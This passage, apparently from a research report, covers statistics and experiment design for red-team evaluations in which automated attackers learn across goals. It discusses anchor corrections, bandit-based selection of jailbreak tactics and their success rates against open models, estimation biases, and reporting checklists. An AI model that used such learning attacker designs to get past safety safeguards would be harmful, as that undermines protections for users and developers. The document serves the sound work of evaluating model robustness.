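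The two invented targets from the discussion of estimands show how inaccurate this correction can be. Experience raised the attacker's ASR from 30% to 35% against X, which has scattered weaknesses, and from 15% to 70% against Y, which has one general weakness. These are shifts of 0.23 and 2.58 logits. If X were the anchor, an experienced attacker's 70% against Y would be corrected only to 65%, although the true cold-start ASR is 15%. If Y were the anchor, the 35% against X would be corrected to 4% instead of 30%.

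Real shifts can be just as uneven. When Gray Swan strengthened its automated attacker, Shade, the success rates in Anthropic's September 2026 coding tests rose by 2.6 logits against Fable 5.1, 4.1 against Fable 5, 4.4 against Sonnet 5 and 5.9 against Opus 5. Opus 5's rate under the earlier attacker was 2.68%, but an analyst estimating it from only the new scores would get 11% using Sonnet 5 as the anchor and 44% using Fable 5.1. An older model answered some of the requests, which complicates the comparison, and the change came from extra training rather than memory built up during a run. But the shifts vary much too widely to justify trusting a single anchor.

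The assumption can also fail when goals differ in difficulty. Suppose the new target's 60% comes from 60 goals on which every attack succeeds and 40 on which none does. The starting attacker might also have scored 60%, so correcting the figure to 45% would introduce an error. With enough data, the experimenter can compare goals of similar difficulty separately.

If the scores of several anchors with different kinds of weakness shift by similar amounts, it is more reasonable to assume equal learning for the new target. If the shifts disagree, a range of corrected scores reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. Each anchor's score must also be able to change as the attacker improves. If attacks on an anchor already succeed for 98% of goals, its score can barely rise, and if they never succeed, its score will stay at zero until the attacker first breaks through.

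An anchor that the attacker can sometimes break can also serve as a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability in question. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends using one to measure how often the test procedure detects that capability, a rate that almost no evaluations report. If an attacker finds nothing in a new target but still breaks the anchor half the time, we at least know that the attacker was working.

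### Keeping the anchor out of the attacker's memory

An attacker that learns from its anchor trials gets extra practice on the anchor, like a candidate who has seen the exam questions. Suppose this practice raises its final ASR on the anchor to 65% instead of 55%. The shift is then 1.02 logits, and the correction lowers the new target's 60% to 35% instead of 45%, which makes the new target look safer than it is.

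To prevent this, the experimenter can pause the run, copy the attacker's memory and test only the copy against the anchor. The copy may adapt within a goal if the attacker normally does so, but the experimenter restores the saved memory before each new goal. After the test, the experimenter deletes the copy and everything it produced, including tool caches and logs that the attacker could read, and resumes the run from the original memory. The experimenter also keeps the anchor's goals out of the main run, because the attacker could practise them there.

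The anchor has to stay fixed, so a saved copy of an open-weight model is safer than a commercial service whose developer may update it without notice. The judge can drift too, so at the end of the run it should regrade the stored responses from the first anchor test. If their ASR rises from 40% to 45%, some of the apparent learning came from a change in the judge's grading.

An anchor becomes less reliable once attacks on it are public, because newer attackers may have learned them in training. GMAC's *Potential Impact of Item Parameter Drift Due to Practice and Curriculum Change* points out that a leaked exam question becomes easier only for the candidates who have seen it. In the same way, a familiar anchor inflates the scores of only those attackers that have learned how to attack it. The experimenter can introduce a replacement while the old anchor is still reliable and test the same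 frozen attackers on both, as exam boards do when they try out new questions alongside old ones.

Human experts are harder to test repeatedly, since nobody can delete what they learned from the anchor. Evaluators could reduce the practice effect by giving them different but equally hard anchor goals each time and not telling them which attempts succeeded. Alternatively, evaluators could divide the experts at random into two groups and test one on the anchor before the campaign and the other after it. No one would take the anchor twice, but differences between the groups would add noise, and with only a handful of experts that noise could easily exceed 0.61 logits.

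## Online learning: how to score a learner on the data it learns from

*Online learning*, a branch of machine learning theory, studies learners that change with every item, unlike an exam candidate, whose ability can be treated as fixed during the exam. The learner makes a choice, sees the result and adjusts before the next choice, much as an attacker with memory does. Some of the field's results apply directly to such an attacker, but others need information that a language model doesn't provide.

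### A tester that learns which attacks to request

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that fits the theory unusually well. It builds instructions from two public lists, one of about 50,500 harmful requests and one of 13,311 tactics. Pairing one request with one tactic gives about 672 million possible instructions, too many to try, so a *contextual bandit* chooses among them. A contextual bandit is a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options, using a description of each, and sees the result only for the option it picked.

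Each round has five steps:

1. A program draws 500 random pairs of request and tactic, and converts each text into ten numbers that represent its meaning.
2. A small neural network with 2,201 weights estimates each pair's chance of success, along with the uncertainty of that estimate.
3. The program draws a random score for each pair from a bell curve with that average and spread, then picks the pair with the highest score. Pairs unlike anything tried before have wide curves, so they sometimes win.
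4. A language model writes an attack based on the chosen pair, the target replies, and a judge marks the result as 1 or 0.
5. The network adjusts its weights to fit the verdict. If the attack succeeded, that exact pair goes on a blocklist.

The language model that writes the attacks remembers nothing between rounds. All the learning is in the selection.

Zymet and colleagues compared the bandit with random selection across 10,000 attempts against each of three older open models. They ran two versions of the bandit, one set to favour exploring and the other to favour exploiting what has worked. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of different requests among the successes.

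| Target | Random | Exploring bandit | Exploiting bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that the system more than doubled the success rate of random selection, but only the exploiting version did. Against Mistral 7B, that version had 125% more successes than random selection but broke only 9% more distinct requests. The exploring version succeeded less often per attempt than the exploiting one, but it broke 25% more distinct requests than random selection.

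The bandit also chooses its own goals, so like the attacker in *ASPIRE*, it can raise its ASR by moving to easier ones. It probably did, because the exploiting version's successful requests became more alike during the run, while its tactics stayed almost as varied as under random selection. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the bandit would improve an attack on a given goal.

In a second test, Zymet and colleagues froze the trained network and gave it the 400 HarmBench requests one at a time, so it could choose only the tactic. With up to 150 attempts per request, the attacker succeeded on all of the requests against Mistral 7B and 93.4% against Llama 3 70B. But this test has no random-tactic baseline, and random tactics could also score highly with that many attempts. If a random tactic worked 2% of the time, 150 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one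 success.

### Score first, learn second

A learner can be scored fairly on its own training data if it is scored on each item before learning from it. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, presented this as the *prequential* approach, short for "predictive sequential". NeurIPS's *Prequential Analysis* points out that cross-validation lets two items each contribute to the other's prediction, which can't happen when every prediction uses only earlier items.

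Dawid and Vovk's *Prequential probability* adds the principle that we should judge a forecaster only by the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that followed, whatever strategy produced the forecasts. This principle suits an attacker with free-text memory, because nobody can write down its update rule.

One of their criteria gives a simple check for learning. It subtracts each forecast p(t), taken from a reset run, from the matching outcome in the carry-over run, adds up the differences, and divides the total by the square root of the sum of p(t) × (1 − p(t)). If the forecasts are right and the run is long enough, the result is roughly a draw from a standard bell curve. In the twenty-goal example, the reset forecasts add up to 5.5 successes with a standard deviation of 1.7. An attacker that achieves 12 is almost four standard deviations above the forecast, so it has very likely learned something.

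Blum, Kalai and Langford, in *Beating the Hold-Out*, studied a version of score-then-learn called *progressive validation*, in which the learner is scored on each test item once, before training on it. They proved that the resulting error estimate satisfies the same standard bound as an estimate from a separate test set of equal size.

For an attacker, let p(m) be its chance of achieving a fresh goal with memory m. With n goals drawn independently from the goal distribution, the bound gives at least a 95% chance that

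the carry-over ASR is within √(ln(40) / 2n) of the average of p(M(0)), p(M(1)), …, p(M(n−1))

The margin is 6.8 percentage points for 400 goals and 30 points for 20.

The bound covers only the memories that the attacker happened to build in this run. A second run might build much better or worse ones, so a carry-over run is still only one observation, as concluded earlier. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile similarly note in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms* that the average quality of a run's successive learners is unlikely to settle near its expected value without strong assumptions about the algorithm. A long run therefore gives a precise score for that run, but repeated runs are needed to show what the attacker usually achieves.

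The bound holds for any form of memory. It also holds for several attempts at one goal if the whole sequence counts as one outcome. The condition on goals is harder to meet. RedCodeAgent's benchmark has 30 variants of each scenario, so what the attacker learns from one variant may help more with the next than it would with a fresh scenario. The bandit's main experiment violates the condition because the bandit picks the goals.

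### The average attacker and the final one

Readers of a carry-over ASR often want to know how dangerous the attacker is by the end of the run. If the attacker's memory never makes it worse, its average chance of success over the run can't exceed its final chance. Apart from sampling error, the ASR is then a lower bound on the final attacker's chance of success, as in the twenty-goal example.

Without that assumption, the theory guarantees much less. At least one of the memories used during the run must be as good as their average, and the expected score of a memory picked at random from the run equals that average. Blum and colleagues state their guarantee for such a random pick. Neither fact covers the last memory, which was not tested on any goal in the run. A single bad update can more than halve a memory's score, as Chen and colleagues found when they built Janus.

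Some theorems average all the learners into one instead of picking one at random. This works when the learners make numerical predictions and the loss is convex, which means the loss of the average prediction is never more than the average loss. An attacker's notebooks can't be averaged this way, and success or failure isn't a convex loss.

Another method, from Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, scores each saved learner on all the items that came after it and penalises learners with few items left. This would work with free-text memories, but with 400 goals it takes about 80,000 tests. Freezing the final memory and testing it on new goals takes far fewer.

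Mixing up the two quantities can produce strange results. Zymet and colleagues trained bandits against one target, froze them and used them for 5,000 attempts against another. They defined "retention" as each frozen bandit's success rate divided by that of a bandit that had learned on the second target. Retention was 119% for the exploring bandit moved from Mistral 7B to Llama 3 70B, as if training on Mistral were better preparation for attacking Llama than training on Llama itself.

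A simpler explanation is that the transferred bandit's 18.4% rate was measured with its memory frozen after 10,000 rounds of practice, while the other bandit's 15.5% is an average over its whole learning period, including the start, when it had learned nothing. Neither figure is reported with a spread, so chance differences between runs may also contribute. Freezing both bandits and testing them on the same fresh requests would show what transfers.

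### Regret, and a target that reacts

*Regret* measures how well a learner chose among its options. It is the number of successes the best single option would have had over the run, minus the number the learner had. If an attacker achieves 45 of 100 goals and the best of its ten tactics would have achieved 60, its regret is 15.

A good learning algorithm's total regret grows more slowly than the number of attempts, so its regret per attempt shrinks towards zero. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) cites a regret bound of √(7Tk ln k) for EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, with k options and T attempts. With ten tactics, that bound allows an average shortfall of 40 percentage points over 1,000 attempts and 4 points over 100,000. Actual regret may be far lower than this worst-case limit, but the guarantee is too loose to be useful at the scale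 of most red-teaming runs.

Low regret also doesn't mean that an attacker is dangerous, because every attacker has zero regret against a target that no tactic can break. Regret can help compare two learning methods on one target, but it's a poor way to compare targets.

Ordinary regret is a misleading score when the target reacts to earlier moves. Suppose a service permanently blocks any account whose first request is blatant. An attacker with 100 goals opens with a blatant request, which fails, and then fails at the other 99 because the account is blocked. Ordinary regret measures only how much a different choice in the current round would have helped, given the attacker's earlier moves. No choice would have helped once the account was blocked, so the regret is zero.

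*Policy regret* compares complete runs instead. If a cautious tactic used from the start would have achieved 30 of the 100 goals, the policy regret is 30. Write S(t; x(1), …, x(t)) for success in round t after the choices x(1) to x(t). For the best fixed choice y, the two definitions are

regret = Σ S(t; x(1), …, x(t−1), y) − Σ S(t; x(1), …, x(t))

policy regret = Σ S(t; y, …, y) − Σ S(t; x(1), …, x(t))

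where the sums run over all rounds and, if there is randomness, take expected values.

Arora and colleagues proved that no learner can keep policy regret low against every reacting opponent with unlimited memory. Their proof uses an opponent whose later behaviour depends entirely on the learner's first move, much like the blocking service. But if the opponent remembers only the last m moves, a learner can repeat one choice for a batch of more than m rounds, learn from the average result and then choose again. With a fixed list of options, this keeps policy regret to the order of T^(2/3), so regret per attempt shrinks as T grows.

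A model with fixed weights that starts every conversation afresh doesn't react to earlier attempts, so ordinary regret is enough. Policy regret matters when a monitor watches the account, the target has its own memory, or the developer fixes weaknesses during the test.

Either way, a more basic difficulty is that regret requires a list of options, and a free-text attacker invents its options as it goes. The experimenter can still name a few fixed strategies, run each from the start against a fresh copy of the target, and report how far the attacker fell short of the best one. The theory fits only loosely even for the bandit of Zymet and colleagues. They refer to a regret analysis of the original algorithm, but their version is given only 500 random pairs each round and blocks the ones that work, so the original guarantee may not hold.

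### Why early failures drag down the record

When an attacker logs how well its tactics work, the averages in that log tend to be too low, even if every entry is correct.

Take a tactic with a true success rate of 0.5. The attacker tries it once, and tries it again only if it succeeded.

| First try | Second try | Probability | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | None | 0.5 | 0 |
| Success | Failure | 0.25 | 0.5 |
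| Success | Success | 0.25 | 1 |

The expected observed average is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375. A success on the first try leads to a second try, which tends to pull the average down towards 0.5, but a first failure leaves the average at zero because there is no second try.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this happens whenever the procedure for choosing options meets two conditions. Better past results from an option must make the procedure no less likely to choose it again, and when the procedure passes over an option, that option's results must not affect its choice among the others. Common bandit algorithms meet both conditions.

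Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the size of the bias:

bias = −Cov(observed average, number of tries) / expected number of tries

In the example, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of tries is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125. They also show that the expected number of successes equals the true rate times the expected number of tries, which here is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Over many runs, dividing total successes by total tries therefore gives a result close to 0.5, whereas averaging the runs' success rates gives one close to 0.375.

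The bias matters for attackers such as AutoRedTeamer, which keeps in memory a running success rate for each attack method. A method that failed early may look weak only because the attacker stopped using it. A developer who uses the same log to decide which weaknesses to fix first could also underestimate that method.

### Weights that correct the record

If the experimenter knows how likely the attacker was to choose each option, a single run can be enough to remove the bias. *Inverse probability weighting* divides each observed outcome by the probability of the choice that produced it:

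estimated rate = (1/T) × Σ (outcome in round t / probability of choosing the option in round t)

The sum covers only the rounds in which the attacker chose the option, but T counts all rounds. An outcome that had a 10% chance of being logged counts ten times, to make up for the nine similar outcomes that, on average, were not logged.

Weighting can't fix the original two-try example, because the chance of a second try after a failure is zero. Suppose instead that the attacker tries again with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure. The expected value of the plain average is then 0.40, while that of the weighted estimate is 0.5, the correct rate. But a single run can still give an impossible estimate. If the first try fails and a second succeeds, the second counts as 1/0.1 = 10, so the weighted estimate is (0 + 10) / 2 = 5, or a success rate of 500%.

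*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) limits these extremes by using a prediction of each outcome to reduce the noise and by giving less weight to rounds in which the option was very unlikely to be chosen. With enough data, this yields ordinary confidence intervals. The selection probabilities must be known and above zero, and the attacker must keep sampling the option often enough. The method also assumes that each option's success rate stays the same throughout the run. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting each round have its own outcome for each option, and estimates the average over rounds.

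An attacker with free-text memory usually fails these requirements. When a language model reads its notes and decides what to try, no one records the probability of that decision. The probability of the exact words would not help much, because the same strategy can be worded in many ways. At temperature zero the model has only one possible choice, so every alternative has probability zero. The notes can also improve how the attacker carries out a strategy, in which case the strategy's success rate depends on what the attacker did earlier.

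A practical solution is to have a separate program choose the strategy and the language model write the attack. The program can pick from a list of strategies with known probabilities, none below, say, 2%. The bandit of Zymet and colleagues is already close to this. Its language model has no memory, so a given pair has a constant chance of success against a fixed target. An experimenter who saved the network at every round could estimate the selection probabilities for broad families of tactics by repeating the random draws a few thousand times, without any calls to the target. This would not work for single pairs, because almost all of the 672 million never come up.

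### Stopping when the result looks good

Deciding when to stop can push the record in the opposite direction. Suppose an evaluator tries a tactic until it first succeeds and then reports successes divided by tries. For a true rate μ, Shin and colleagues give the expected result as

μ × ln(1/μ) / (1 − μ)

That is 0.69 when the true rate is 0.5, and 0.26 when it is 0.1. Reporting only the option with the best record also biases the result upwards, as probably happened when Zhou and colleagues picked the best of ten attack combinations. If a learning attacker stops early and only its best-scoring tactic is reported, the result has biases in both directions, so it could be too high or too low overall.

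Repeated checking causes a related problem for error bars. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the evaluator computes it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. An evaluator who checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the interval excludes a claimed rate will wrongly reject a true claim about 19% of the time.

A *confidence sequence* is the usual remedy. It gives an interval after every observation, with a 95% chance that all of them are right at once, so the evaluator can look at any time and stop for any reason. Hadad and colleagues point to work by Robbins (1970) and Howard and colleagues (2021) on bounds for adaptive data that can serve this purpose. A simple version divides the 5% error among all possible stopping points, which gives a margin after n goals of

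√(ln(2n(n + 1) / 0.05) / 2n)

The margin is 25 percentage points after 100 goals and 9.4 after 1,000. The single-look bound from progressive validation gives 13.6 and 4.3, so being able to stop at any time roughly doubles the margin. More refined confidence sequences have narrower margins.

The method works with free-text memory because it allows outcomes to depend on the past, provided that the interval is for the average chance of success over the goals so far. That average changes as the attacker learns, so an interval that is valid after 40 goals can still be a poor guide to how often the attacker would succeed over 400.

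Another way to test a claim continuously is to bet against it. Dawid and Vovk imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against a forecaster at odds the forecaster considers fair. If the forecasts are good, the gambler shouldn't get rich. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) uses the same idea in a test that compares two sets of forecasts on the data as they arrive.

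Suppose a developer claims that an attacker never has more than a 10% chance of achieving the next goal, whatever it has learned. The gambler's money doubles after each success and shrinks to eight ninths after each failure. If the claim is true, the gambler can't gain on average, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in twenty. Five successes in the first eight goals would bring the total to about £22, which is good evidence against the claim. The evaluator can stop there without further correction.

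### Learning from repeated access to a test set

Even a frozen attacker can be overfitted to its test if its developers keep using the same goals to improve it. If they test 100 versions of an attacker's instructions on the same 100 goals, and each version has a true ASR of 50%, the best version will score about 62% on average, assuming independent results, but would average 50% on new goals. AutoDAN-Turbo has a more direct form of this problem because the attacker itself made five practice passes through the benchmark goals.

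The *reusable holdout* of Dwork and colleagues (2015) lets an analyst use a test set many times. The analyst can study one set of data freely but can query a second, hidden set only through a program, which compares the answers from the two sets. When they roughly agree, the program returns the answer from the first set, which reveals very little about the hidden one. When they disagree, it returns the hidden set's answer with random noise added and deducts one from a limited allowance of such answers. The noise stops the analyst from gradually fitting chance patterns in the hidden data.

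Nie and colleagues point out that work of this kind deals with fixed data and an analyst who adapts, while a bandit changes which data get collected. An attacker with free-text memory both adapts and changes which data get collected. The reusable holdout suits it poorly because the attacker has to read a goal to attack it, and the transcript of one attempt can reveal far more than a noisy average. Once the attacker has written a lesson from a hidden goal in its notes, adding noise to the score doesn't remove it.

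The method fits better when the attacker's developer is the analyst. The developer submits a new version of the attacker, and the program runs a frozen copy of it on the hidden goals, deletes the transcripts, and returns only the protected score. *RedEvoAgent* could use such a program when checking revisions of its written guide, and Janus could use one when checking changes to memory.

Both would need many more goals than such checks typically use. Near a 50% success rate, even a score on 100 goals has a standard error of 5 points before the program adds any noise. A developer who wants to detect improvements of two or three points therefore needs thousands of hidden goals. With fewer goals, it is safer to set aside a final group and use it only once.

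## How to design and report a test with a learning evaluator

How best to test a target with a learning attacker depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Someone choosing between two models needs a fair comparison, while someone defending one model may need to know how much an attacker would achieve over a long campaign.

| Question | Design |
|---|---|
| Which target better resists an attacker that has never seen it? | A reset run on each target |
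| Which target better resists an attacker with a given amount of experience? | A frozen run on each target, using identical copies of one memory |
| Which target better resists an attacker that has prepared for it? | Separate practice on each target with the same budget, then a frozen run |
| How much would a persistent attacker achieve in a whole campaign? | Several carry-over runs, all from the same starting memory |

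Reset runs are the natural first choice for comparing targets, because goal order can't affect them and another laboratory can repeat them without a copy of the evaluator's memory. But they leave out learning, so they can favour a target with one general weakness, like the invented target Y. Frozen runs after practice on each target would expose that weakness. Only carry-over runs measure a whole campaign, but they are the hardest to repeat.

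### One memory, two targets

Testing target A and then target B with one attacker whose memory carries over favours A, because the attacker has already practised by the time it reaches B. If A and B were identical and each faced the shuffled goals of the twenty-goal example, the attacker would score 58% against A and 65% against B, because it would almost certainly have a success in memory when it started on B.

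Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients take two drugs one after the other. They often give half the patients the drugs in the opposite order, so that any lasting effect of the first drug distorts the results for both drugs equally. This works less well for attackers, because practice on A may help against B more than the reverse.

Suppose a beginner scores 20% against A and 40% against B. Practice on A raises the score against B to 60%, but practice on B raises the score against A only to 25%. Averaging the two orders gives 22.5% for A and 50% for B, a gap of 27.5 points instead of the beginner's 20. Transfer can be uneven in real tests too. CAISI found that attacks developed against robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the reverse.

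With an AI attacker, the evaluator can avoid the problem by copying the attacker's starting memory, using one copy against each target and keeping the copies apart. Each copy has to include everything the attacker retains. In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, for example, the program that manages an agent's memory saves what it has learned to a file on disk, which carries over to later runs. Deleting only the agent's stored task records would leave that file in place.

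Nobody can copy a human tester, so a test with people needs separate groups for the two targets, or an anchor like those exam boards use.

### Keeping practice apart from scoring

A frozen run needs one set of goals for building the memory and another for scoring it. How to divide the goals depends on what counts as a new one. RedCodeAgent's benchmark has 30 close variants of each of 27 scenarios, so a random split would almost certainly put variants of every scenario in both sets. The score would then measure how well the attacker handles new variants of familiar scenarios. To measure how well it handles unfamiliar scenarios, the experimenter has to keep all variants of a scenario in the same set.

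Goals used to choose between versions of the attacker's memory also count as practice, even if the attacker stores nothing from them. The test also needs a run on the scoring goals with the attacker's memory reset. AutoDAN-Turbo lacked this comparison.

A report on a saved memory should name the system, requests and judge used to develop it. Chouldechova and colleagues define an attack method partly by these three, and allow each to differ from the one used for scoring.

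### Four orders that balance difficulty

Ye and colleagues recommend several full runs and randomised task orders for agents that learn. Random orders work well for estimating the average over all possible orders, but a small sample of them will probably not include the two extremes, easy to hard and hard to easy.

A balanced design includes both. The experimenter first uses a reset run to sort the goals into four equal blocks, from block 1 (easiest) to block 4 (hardest), and then makes four carry-over runs:

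| Run | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
| 2 | Block 2 | Block 4 | Block 1 | Block 3 |
| 3 | Block 3 | Block 1 | Block 4 | Block 2 |
| 4 | Block 4 | Block 3 | Block 2 | Block 1 |

Each block appears once in every position and directly follows each of the other blocks once. The experimenter reshuffles the goals within each block for every run. Across the four runs combined, each quarter contains the same goals, so easier goals can't explain a rise in the attacker's success rate from the first quarter to the last.

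To separate the effect of a particular order from luck, the experimenter still has to run each order at least twice.

### Five runs in one order, or in five

How much repeated runs help depends on what changes between them. *Memory as a Controlled Process* reports that, on a stream of 134 household tasks, the standard deviation of its success rate was 1.8 points from task order and 1.1 points from randomness in the language model's output.

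If the two sources are independent, their variances add. With J different orders and K runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

√(1.8² / J + 1.1² / (J × K))

| Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 run | 2.1 points |
| 5 runs, all in one order | 1.9 points |
| 5 runs in 5 orders | 0.9 points |
| 10 runs, all in one order | 1.8 points |
| 10 runs, two in each of 5 orders | 0.9 points |
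| 10 runs in 10 orders | 0.7 points |

Five runs in the same order are barely better than one, because each repeats whatever advantage or disadvantage that order gives. Even a thousand such runs would leave an error of 1.8 points. Changing the order for each of the five runs takes no more testing and cuts their error by about half.

This calculation applies when the experimenter wants the average over orders. If attackers would encounter the goals in one known order, the effect of that order is part of what the test should measure, and five runs in that order would have an error of only 0.5 points.

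The two standard deviations are uncertain. *Memory as a Controlled Process* used five runs and changed both the order and the model's random choices each time. That design alone can't separate the two sources of variation, and the paper doesn't explain how it separated them. It reports an overall score of 67.9% ± 2.1 without defining the ±, though the two standard deviations combine to give 2.1 for a single run. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2.1 estimated from five runs is compatible with a true value from about 1.3 to 6 points.

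When comparing two targets, the experimenter can get a more precise result by using the same orders for both. If each order helps the attacker equally against both targets, its effect cancels out of the difference. With the figures above and five shared orders, the difference between the two average scores would then have an error of 0.7 points. If the order effects for the two targets were unrelated, the error would be 1.3 points, the same as with separate orders.

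In a report for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe statistical models that divide the variation in benchmark scores among its sources and estimate how hard each question is. A similar model could separate the effects of targets, goals, orders and chance in a test with a learning attacker. The model would also need a term for position in the run, and the test would need to repeat at least some orders.

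### What existing standards cover

Medical researchers have long reported *adaptive trials*, in which early results can alter the rest of the trial, for example by ending the use of a dose that isn't working. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement* (Dimairo, Pallmann and colleagues, 2020) extends CONSORT, the usual checklist for reporting randomised trials, to cover adaptive designs. According to *Development process of a consensus-driven CONSORT extension for randomised trials*, the extended checklist has seven new items and nine modified ones, and researchers who follow it report the adaptive features they planned in advance.

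That requirement transfers well to AI testing, because an evaluator can set the rules for choosing goals, updating memory and stopping before the run, then report any departures from them. But in an adaptive drug trial, researchers usually change only how they allocate treatments or when they stop, and the drug stays the same. A learning attacker changes after every goal, so a written plan can't fully describe it. The report also needs records of what the attacker's memory contained during the run.

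NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance for AI benchmarks, in January 2026. The draft has sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It covers only automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to publish guidance on other kinds of evaluation later.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guidance excludes red teaming, but two of its rules are still useful.

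Evaluators should apply the same scoring criteria and graders to every model, even if the test adapts its prompts to bring out each model's best performance. It can therefore be fair to let an attacker practice separately on each target, provided the same judges score the results for every target. Evaluators who improve a test over successive runs should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A learning attacker changes part of the test after every goal, so its logs should contain the same information.

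STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, also started with benchmarks. Its first version (2025) covers those on chemical and biological risks.

### How much evidence a failed attack supplies

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* deals with red teaming directly and asks how much a test that finds nothing should reassure us. Let q₁ be the chance that a test procedure produces a harmful result from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptably safe one. If n independent trials all find nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

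[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Suppose an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 9 (0.1/0.9). If the campaign instead broke 85% of acceptable models, a failure would cut those odds only by a factor of 1.5 (0.1/0.15). The attack success rate against unsafe models is the same in both cases, but the second campaign provides much less evidence about whether a model is unsafe.

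A fixed benchmark can provide even less evidence when harmful responses are rare. Suppose an unsafe model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%. Seeing no harmful responses to 520 prompts then lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by only 23%.

For an adaptive attacker, the sample size n is the number of campaigns. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the last, has run one trial. If an evaluator took the 90% and 10% rates for whole campaigns but counted ten attempts within one campaign as ten trials, the ninefold reduction would become a reduction of about 3.5 billion times (9^10). A second campaign that starts with the first one's notes doesn't count as a replication, because independent trials can't share state.

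The rates above are only illustrative, and the real values of q₁ and q₀ are hard to estimate. An evaluator can estimate q₁ on a model known to be unsafe, but estimating q₀ requires models already known to be acceptable. Both rates also depend on the attacker's experience, so the evaluator has to measure them with the same starting memory and budget as in the real test.

The paper's reporting template has 22 entries, including the unit that counts as a trial, the number of trials and the two rates. It has no entry for memory, goal order or the attacker's budget, so two evaluators could fill it in identically even if they gave their attackers very different amounts of practice.

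### A reporting list, filled in

A report on a learning attacker therefore needs additional entries. The table below shows them for an invented test of an AI assistant that handles email. The evaluator wants to know how much a persistent attacker would achieve over 120 goals.

| Entry | Why readers need it | Invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting memory and its origin | Attackers with the same name can have different experience | No notes; four published attack methods supplied as tools; all caches cleared before each run |
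| Update rule | It controls what the attacker can learn from one goal and use on the next | One note of up to 100 words after every goal; five most similar notes retrieved for the next; code and model version archived |
| Goal order and seeds | Order can change the score | Four blocks of 30, in the four balanced orders; random seeds 11 to 14 |
| Budgets | More attempts or practice can raise the score | Ten attempts per goal; up to 1,200 per run; no practice beforehand |
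| Stopping rule | Stopping at a convenient moment biases the score | Each goal ends at the first success or tenth attempt; each run ends after 120 goals; no runs discarded |
| Number of full runs, with every score | Each run is one observation | Four runs: 40.0%, 37.5%, 35.0% and 32.5% (average 36%) |
| Results by position | An average hides learning | 26%, 35%, 41% and 43% in successive quarters |
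| Reset baseline | It shows what the attacker achieves without carry-over | 25% on the 120 goals; 25% on 60 new goals |
| Frozen baseline | It shows how useful the finished memory is on new goals | 43% on the same 60 new goals, averaged over the four final memories |
| Judge version | A change in the judge can look like learning | One version of a program that checks the mailbox; people confirmed all 323 successes |
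| Logs | Others can check the scores and the attacker's state | Every transcript, and a copy of the memory after every goal, in restricted storage |

The average of 36% is a fair estimate for a campaign of 120 goals, but it hides the attacker's improvement from 26% at the start to 43% at the end. Since the design balances difficulty across the quarters, this improvement is good evidence of learning. The frozen run supports this, because the finished memories raised the success rate on new goals from 25% to 43%.

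The evidence about order is much weaker. The easy-to-hard run scored 7.5 points higher than the hard-to-easy run, but the difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about six points from chance alone, even if the goals were independent.

Results by position in the task sequence matter even when the average seems sufficient. *Memory as a Controlled Process* compared two versions of its memory controller over 400 tasks. The version that could also merge or delete memory entries was one point worse on the first 100 tasks and eight points better on the last 100. The overall difference of three points would mislead anyone planning a much shorter or longer run.

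A report also needs to state whether a saved memory was still being updated during the scored run. In the same paper, a controller that had already learned on household tasks scored 35% on science tasks when frozen and 39% when it could keep learning. Chance could explain the difference of four tasks out of 100, but only the second score includes any learning during the science tasks.

An evaluator who wants the option of stopping early should say so in the stopping entry before the run starts and name the method that allows it, such as a confidence sequence.

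### What the extra runs cost

The invented test needs up to 9,000 attempts, seven and a half times as many as a single carry-over run. The four carry-over runs take up to 4,800, the four frozen runs 2,400 and the two reset baselines 1,800. Ye and colleagues mention cost as one reason earlier studies of web agents usually reported only one run.

Some ways to shorten a test do little harm. Testing one final memory instead of four would save 1,800 attempts, though it wouldn't show how much the memories differ in quality. Using one reset run both to sort the goals and as the baseline, as the invented test does, also saves a run.

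Shortening the carry-over runs to 60 goals would halve their cost but also change what they measure, because the attacker would have less time to learn. In a frozen run, using fewer randomly chosen goals makes the estimate less precise, but it still describes the same attacker.

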